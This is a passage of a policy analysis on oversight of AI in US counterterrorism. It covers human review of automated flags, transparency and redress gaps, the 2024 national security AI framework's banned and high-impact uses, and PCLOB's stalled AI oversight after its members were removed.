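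A federal court in Kentucky has since taken a similar view. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 the judge let his suit against a detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. If Osorio's complaint is accurate, the detective ignored an existing police department policy that allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, much the same rule that EPIC had recommended to the board.

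Usher gave two examples that call for different kinds of review, a request to detain someone and an imminent cyberattack. Before a detention, there is usually time for a person to check the evidence (a human "in the loop"). During a cyberattack, waiting for approval could let the attack succeed, so it may be better for the software to act immediately while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). It also matters whether the agency can undo the action, because it can unblock an internet address within minutes but can't give someone back the time they spent in detention.

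A human reviewer may not be the one making the decision. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical loan officer whose rules allow loans only to people with credit scores above 580. If the officer refuses a loan to an applicant who scores exactly 580, the software has in effect made the decision. An analyst who must forward every name above a certain risk score would be in the same position.

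Reviewers who are free to disagree may still trust the software too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI distrusted it slightly, while those who knew a little relied on it too heavily. This over-reliance leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public rather than analysts, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could lead reviewers to rely on AI too heavily.

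Agencies could measure how well reviewers catch errors by inserting known false matches into the reviewers' work. Airport X-ray machines similarly project images of weapons onto scans of real bags to test screeners. An agency that presents human review as its main safeguard should be able to say how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

### Transparency

Outsiders have trouble checking government systems because official descriptions of them are often outdated or missing. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment, which analyzes the privacy risks of an information system, but exempts national security systems. The ACLU and Brennan Center complained to the board that the assessments DHS and the FBI are required to write are often late, absent or missing critical information. DHS also writes many more privacy threshold analyses, which are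 initial judgments about a program's effect on privacy, but doesn't publish them.

AI makes assessments go out of date faster. If a vendor replaces the model behind a tool, the tool may make quite different errors even though the database and users stay the same. The ACLU and Brennan Center wanted the assessments to explain what AI systems infer about people as well as what they collect. Agencies should probably also have to write a new assessment whenever a change to the model is big enough to need new testing.

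The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Most of DHS has to comply. In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that the department's inventory was incomplete, and complaints continued in October 2026. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had fallen short of even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration. Levinson-Waldman has often written for the Brennan Center, so this is the judgment of a longstanding critic. Still, if a department that is legally required to publish has these problems, it would be unwise to expect much from exempt agencies.

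Commercial secrecy adds to government secrecy. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the use of opaque AI by secretive agencies a "double black box", according to Carnegie Mellon University's report on a March 2026 lecture. Nelson had made much the same objection at the forum. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* describes a less obvious problem, which is that AI tools shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. A lawyer can read a targeting rule and object to it, but may never hear about a threshold that an engineer chose.

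Landau and colleagues argued that contractors should not be able to use trade secrets to block a challenge, and that agencies should deal with this when they buy a system. That is sensible because an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It would also help the board, which can't on its own compel companies to provide information. A vendor could show its test results to officials with security clearances without publishing them.

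The usual argument for government secrecy is that terrorists who know what a system looks for can avoid it. This is a good reason to hide the exact signals and thresholds, but not the error rate or the system's existence. For systems that have to stay classified, the ACLU and Brennan Center similarly asked agencies to disclose at least the system's existence, its general purpose, roughly how it works, its effects on people's rights and the rules for using it.

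### Redress

Williams compared correcting AI's mistakes with correcting credit reports, which people can inspect and dispute. Landau and colleagues trace those rights to the 1960s, when computers let banks share information about borrowers and calculate who was likely to default. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so. The person can then dispute an entry, and the credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

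The process depends on that first notice from the lender. Landau and colleagues, including former board member James Dempsey, likewise call notice "an essential prerequisite of contestability", the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Following a workshop in January 2024, they recommended that agencies consult the public before adopting an automated system and tell people when software has played a part in deciding their case.

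A counterterrorism agency often can't do this without warning a suspect. The ACLU and Brennan Center explained that Americans can find out whether they are on the No Fly List, but the government can withhold its reasons and evidence. It won't confirm that someone is on another watchlist, or that a risk prediction system flagged them for questioning at the border. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, spent years on the No Fly List before the government removed him in 2016 without explaining why it had listed him. The government argued that his removal ended his lawsuit, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in March 2024.

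Credit reports are also an imperfect model because the right to dispute an entry mainly deals with wrong information about a person. Landau and colleagues describe several other ways in which a decision can go wrong:

- The developers trained the system on inaccurate, biased or irrelevant data.
- The software doesn't correctly reflect the law or policy behind the program.
- A person misunderstands the system's recommendation.
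- The tool works with probabilities and makes some errors even when everyone does their job perfectly.

Eddington's hypothetical doctoral student would need a chance to add to the file that they study extremism. A right to correct errors would not help, because everything in the file was true. Landau and colleagues would let people present relevant facts that the automated process had left out, at least when they have a due process right to contest the decision.

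They also wanted agencies to be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, so that the same inputs give the same output. This is difficult with a commercial language model, because it may answer the same question differently each time and the vendor may soon replace it. The agency would have to keep the exact version of the model, its settings and everything the analyst typed. Otherwise, it may be unable to work out why the software flagged someone.

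Existing law helps less here than Winn's general argument suggests. The Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct government records about themselves, but agencies can exempt many law enforcement and intelligence files. The Constitution is more flexible. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. In the screening example, the risk of error is very high because 999 in 1,000 flags are wrong. But if a flag only leads an analyst to reread a file, each person loses little, and a court might not require a hearing.

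When the government can't notify people, someone with a security clearance could challenge decisions for them. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for a person who can't see it. More modestly, the board could check a random sample of flagged people to see whether the evidence supports the flags. Landau and colleagues advised agencies to count challenges, since a large number may indicate a flawed system. But people can't challenge decisions they don't know about, so a low count in a secret program wouldn't show that the system works, and sampling would be more informative. Neither remedy is as good as asking the person, because a special advocate who has seen the secret evidence generally can't discuss the case with the client, and the board's staff couldn't ask the doctoral student about the books.

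## The October 2024 memorandum and the board's later work

At the forum, Franklin told the panelists that she expected the White House memorandum that month and asked what gaps would remain. Winn couldn't discuss the draft. Bogen urged the board to check that agencies applied the memorandum narrowly. Biden signed it on 24 October, three months after the deadline in his executive order.

Much of the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about competition. It directs departments to attract foreign AI experts, build computing facilities and protect American companies from foreign spies. It also warns that the country could lose ground to strategic competitors if the government moves too slowly. Usher had made much the same argument at the forum. The detailed rules for agencies' use of AI are in a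 companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

The framework covers AI that agencies use as part of a national security system. All other federal uses stayed under the budget office's memo, M-24-10, or its successor. This boundary is a good reason to take Bogen's advice seriously, because if an agency classifies a screening tool as a national security system, the civilian rules on notice and remedies no longer apply to it.

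### Prohibited and high-impact uses

Under the framework, agencies may not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion, disability or similar traits
- infer someone's emotional state from data about them, unless there is a lawful and justified reason
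- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status or entry to the United States
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

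The bans on unlawful suppression and unlawful disadvantage add little, because the law already prohibited both. The word "solely" weakens the first ban, on profiling. An agency could still profile Eddington's hypothetical doctoral student, because the file combined the student's reading with a rifle purchase and a suspicious contact.

The ban on inferring traits from biometrics seems written with Faception in mind, but it wouldn't cover the company's "terrorist classifier" because the listed traits don't include being dangerous or a terrorist. The ban on inferring emotions could apply to the sentiment analysis that the FBI bought with Babel X, though an agency might argue that counterterrorism is a lawful and justified reason. The framework's only example of such a reason is the health of consenting government staff, which suggests a narrower exception.

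High-impact uses are legal but need extra safeguards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to rights, safety or national security, among other things. The framework also presumes that a use is high-impact if the AI controls or significantly influences certain activities. One of these is classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, where the result could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or ability to enter the country. Others include tracking people in real time from biometrics alone and producing finished intelligence analysis solely with AI.

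This roughly matches the division among the panelists. The extra requirements usually wouldn't apply to Souleles's software for ranking overnight reports, but they would apply to a tool that scores travelers as possible terrorists. Faception's product would also count as high-impact, so an agency using it would have to show that it worked.

### Required practices and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before using such a system, an agency must write a risk and impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures. The assessment should show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system.

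The agency must also test the system in a realistic setting, check whether its performance differs significantly between demographic groups, train the operators and keep monitoring the system. If it can't see the data behind a commercial model, it has to obtain a sufficient description from the vendor. These requirements would partly answer Nelson's objection to secret agencies using opaque software, at least inside the government.

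Under the framework, someone who did not help develop the system should evaluate it, but only "to the extent practicable". The framework suggests the agency's chief AI officer as a possible evaluator. That officer is also responsible for removing barriers to AI and promoting its benefits, normally chairs the internal board that receives the evaluation, and can waive the minimum practices. An official who wants a project to succeed could therefore hold the main roles in checking it.

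A waiver lasts up to a year, and the officer can renew it. The officer must explain in writing why following a practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, or would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. "Unacceptable impediment" is the loosest ground, since any test that delays an urgent system could qualify. The officer must report each waiver to the department's head and the President's national security adviser within three days. The officer can waive only the minimum practices, not the prohibitions.

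### How the rules compare with what the forum asked for

| Theme | What agencies must do for high-impact AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in a realistic setting before use | Any maximum error rate, or publication of results |
| Bias | Look for significant performance gaps between groups | A limit on how large a gap may be |
| Human review | Train operators, counter overreliance and name who is accountable | A duty to have a person approve each decision |
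| Transparency | List uses for the White House each year and publish the number of waivers | A public list of the uses themselves |
| Redress | Offer notice and appeal to federal personnel | Notice or appeal for anyone else |

The rules are strongest on testing and bias. The requirement for realistic tests addresses Tabassi's doubts about laboratory results. The measures of bias include overall accuracy and precision, which is the share of a tool's flags that are correct.

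Agencies must reduce the risk that staff trust AI too much, but they don't have to measure how many errors human reviewers catch. They must ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", which would allow either person-by-person approval or general supervision. An agency could probably comply by having one official supervise thousands of automated flags.

Each year, an agency must send the national security adviser an inventory describing every high-impact use, its purpose, its risks and how the agency manages them. The ACLU and Brennan Center had wanted a public inventory, but the public would get only an unclassified count of waivers, lists of any categories that departments added to the prohibited and high-impact uses, and whatever the agencies' privacy officers could release in annual reports.

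The framework's largest omission is redress. If AI contributes to an adverse decision about a government employee's job or security clearance, the agency must tell the employee. It must also offer human reconsideration and a possible remedy where practicable. The framework requires none of this for a traveler whom similar software flags as a suspected terrorist. For people who aren't government employees, it lists procedures to "redress complaints" among the tasks that agencies "should" consider giving their oversight officials.

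Secrecy doesn't fully explain this, because the government already had a redress process that works without notice. Executive Order 14086, which Biden signed in 2022, lets citizens of designated foreign countries complain that US signals intelligence agencies handled their data unlawfully. A special court, assisted by a special advocate, can review the complaint and order a remedy without confirming that anyone spied on the person. According to PCLOB's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the board's role includes advising on the choice of judges and reviewing the process each year. The framework could have created a similar process for people whom AI wrongly flags, including Americans.

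The data rules are also unfinished. By July 2025 departments were supposed to have policies for handling models trained on information that later turned out to be inaccurate, improperly obtained or too sensitive. The framework therefore required departments to address the problem of removing one person's messages from a trained model, but it did not specify whether they had to retrain or delete the model.

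### Supporters, critics and legal force

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption. He argued that officials become cautious when they don't know what the rules allow. His argument is plausible for ordinary document work, since an analyst who knows that translation isn't high-impact can begin without a long assessment. It is less convincing for tools that assess people, because the rules for those tools are often meant to make officials cautious.

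Patrick Toomey of the ACLU argued that the policy did not go far enough and that national security agencies should not police themselves. The text supports his criticism, because the evaluators, the officers who grant waivers and the officials who receive the inventories all work for the executive branch, and most of them work for the agency that wants the system. Brewminate also carried a call for independent oversight, which Congress could provide by expanding the board's jurisdiction and resources.

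Neither document gives individuals much legal protection. A footnote to the framework rules out any enforceable right against the government, so a person harmed by an untested system couldn't sue for a breach of the testing rule. The White House can also amend the framework through a meeting of deputies on the National Security Council, without involving Congress or seeking public comment.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, but this did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate presidential directive. Three days later Trump ordered a review of everything the government had done under the revoked order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. The review covered the memorandum because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of the order.

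In April 2025 the budget office replaced M-24-10, the memo whose appendix supplies part of the framework's list of high-impact uses. An agency's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the old appendix still applied.

### The board's own work on AI

No published document links the board's AI work to the memorandum. The board isn't among the memorandum's many addressees, and the framework doesn't mention the board. The board's report to Congress for July to December 2024 doesn't mention the memorandum, although Biden signed it in that period. On AI, the board reported only that a working group was following developments and considering areas for oversight.

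Franklin signed the board's financial report on 13 November 2024, less than three weeks after the memorandum came out. The report's review of the year left out the memorandum because the fiscal year had ended in September. But the report's AI plans for the following year didn't mention it either, although it contained the most important new rules on the subject.

The board could have offered advice on the draft, but it acknowledged that it can advise an agency only if the agency agrees and supplies the necessary information. In one case that year, the board asked for information to decide whether to offer advice and didn't get it. The board didn't identify the subject of that request, so there's no good reason to assume it was the memorandum.

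An older law indirectly connects the framework to the board. It requires agencies' privacy officers to report on their work to Congress and the board at least once a year, and the framework requires them to include every AI waiver in those reports, with its scope and justification. In principle, the board would learn which agencies had waived which safeguards.

Agencies don't submit the reports reliably. PCLOB received only five in fiscal 2024, from the Treasury, the CIA, DHS, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The law also requires reports from the FBI and the Justice and Defense Departments, among others. Some agencies may have been late, but the board can't force any of them to report.

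The board had held the forum, invited comments, and asked the agencies it oversees for their inventories of AI uses. Staff were to analyze this material in fiscal 2025 and propose investigations to the members. This approach was sensible but slow. The board opened one new oversight project of any kind in fiscal 2024, against a target of two.

### Where the panelists wanted the board to look

Two panelists, Souleles and Winn, wanted the board to start by checking whether agencies follow their own policies, while a third, Garvie, wanted it to start with predictive systems.

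The board is well suited to checking compliance because its access to classified records would let it find out whether a required test took place. The framework made this easier by turning vague principles into requirements for specific documents. However, an agency can comply fully with a bad policy. It could complete the assessment for a terrorism-prediction tool, train the operators and record the risks, and the tool could still flag thousands of innocent people.

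Garvie's priority is better because predictions can do great harm and are especially hard for outsiders to check. The board could also combine the two approaches. It could ask for a list of every AI tool that classifies people as suspected terrorists, then read the tests and waivers for those tools first. An agency that couldn't produce a test would have broken the rules, and a test with poor results would show that the rules were too weak.

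The board had to be selective. Brewminate counted only eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments since the board's creation. By September 2024 the board had filled 85% of its 43 authorized full-time positions. New employees needed top-secret clearances, which normally took several months, and the board complained that a legal cap on pay made it hard to compete for staff with the agencies it oversees.

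### The removals and the court case

Soon after Trump took office, the White House asked Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc to resign. They refused, and it removed them on 27 January 2025. Franklin had only days left in her term, but the other two had years left in theirs. Williams was then the only member, two short of a quorum.

Felten and LeBlanc sued. The board's statute doesn't specify whether a President needs a reason to remove a member. The government argued that without an explicit limit the President could remove members at will. Felten and LeBlanc cited the board's purpose and history. The 2004 law had members serve at the President's pleasure, and Congress deleted those words in 2007 when it made the board independent.

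In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington ruled for Felten and LeBlanc. He concluded that members couldn't oversee the executive branch independently if the President could dismiss them for doing so. The government appealed, and that summer the appeals court put the ruling on hold, which kept both men out of office while the case continued.

The timing was especially bad for the AI work because at the end of 2024 the board had an AI working group but no AI investigation. Williams said in early 2025 that staff would continue projects that members had approved while there was a quorum. Members had not yet approved the AI proposals. When the framework's minimum practices took effect in April 2025, the board lacked the quorum to approve a review of whether agencies were following them.

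Losing members had slowed the board before. PCLOB's *Semi-Annual Reports* page lists a single report for the period from June 2021 to June 2022, and the board also lacked a quorum for part of that time.

### Reports without a quorum

Under the board's policy for such periods, the one remaining member could approve the release of staff reports. Reports followed in 2025 on face recognition at airports, in November 2025 on the FBI's use of open-source and commercial data, and in April 2026 on Section 702. The board had been working on all three subjects before the removals, and none of the reports was a general review of AI in counterterrorism.

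The airport report dealt most directly with an AI tool. The Transportation Security Administration had been testing machines that compare a traveler's face with the photo on their identity document. This is much safer than searching a database of millions, because the software has only one photo to compare and an officer can check a failed match on the spot. PCLOB had wanted the review to explain the technology to the public and recommend improvements. The work was useful, but face matching at a checkpoint doesn't predict who will become a terrorist, so it wasn't Garvie's first priority.

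The FBI review was closer to the concerns at the forum. It covered the publicly available data that the bureau gets from open sources and commercial suppliers, the same kind of material that Babel X analyzes. Rules on buying and keeping such data limit what any AI tool can later infer from it, but checking whether the inferences are right requires testing the tool.

Section 702 matters for AI because software can now read intercepted messages that no analyst has opened. The report came out the month the law was due to expire, so it could inform Congress's decision about renewing it. The lack of other members mattered most on Section 702, because the board had split three to two when it last reported on the law, in September 2023. The majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and Williams was one of the two members who disagreed.

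Critics object that a report approved by one person isn't really the work of a bipartisan board. The limit on seats per party means that a full board always includes people from outside the President's party. A single member can decide what staff publish without persuading anyone or answering a published dissent. That member also knows that the President has just removed three colleagues.

The board says in its defense that its staff can still investigate and inform the public. Williams promised that the staff would "continue diligently working" on the review of safeguards for signals intelligence. The review matters to European governments because their citizens' data flows to the United States under an agreement that relies on those safeguards. Staff reports are better than none, since a finding that an agency kept data for too long would be just as accurate with one board member as with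 a full board.

Recommendations are different because they require weighing security against liberty, which Congress wanted members with differing views to do together. For example, a single-member report on whether the FBI should need a warrant deserves less weight than one that members from both parties have debated.

The board's AI work stalled when the members left, even though the board had more staff in 2024 than the year before. Expanding its budget and jurisdiction, as some critics propose, therefore wouldn't solve this problem. A law that let staff open investigations without a quorum would have helped more, since they had already collected the public's comments and asked for the agencies' inventories.
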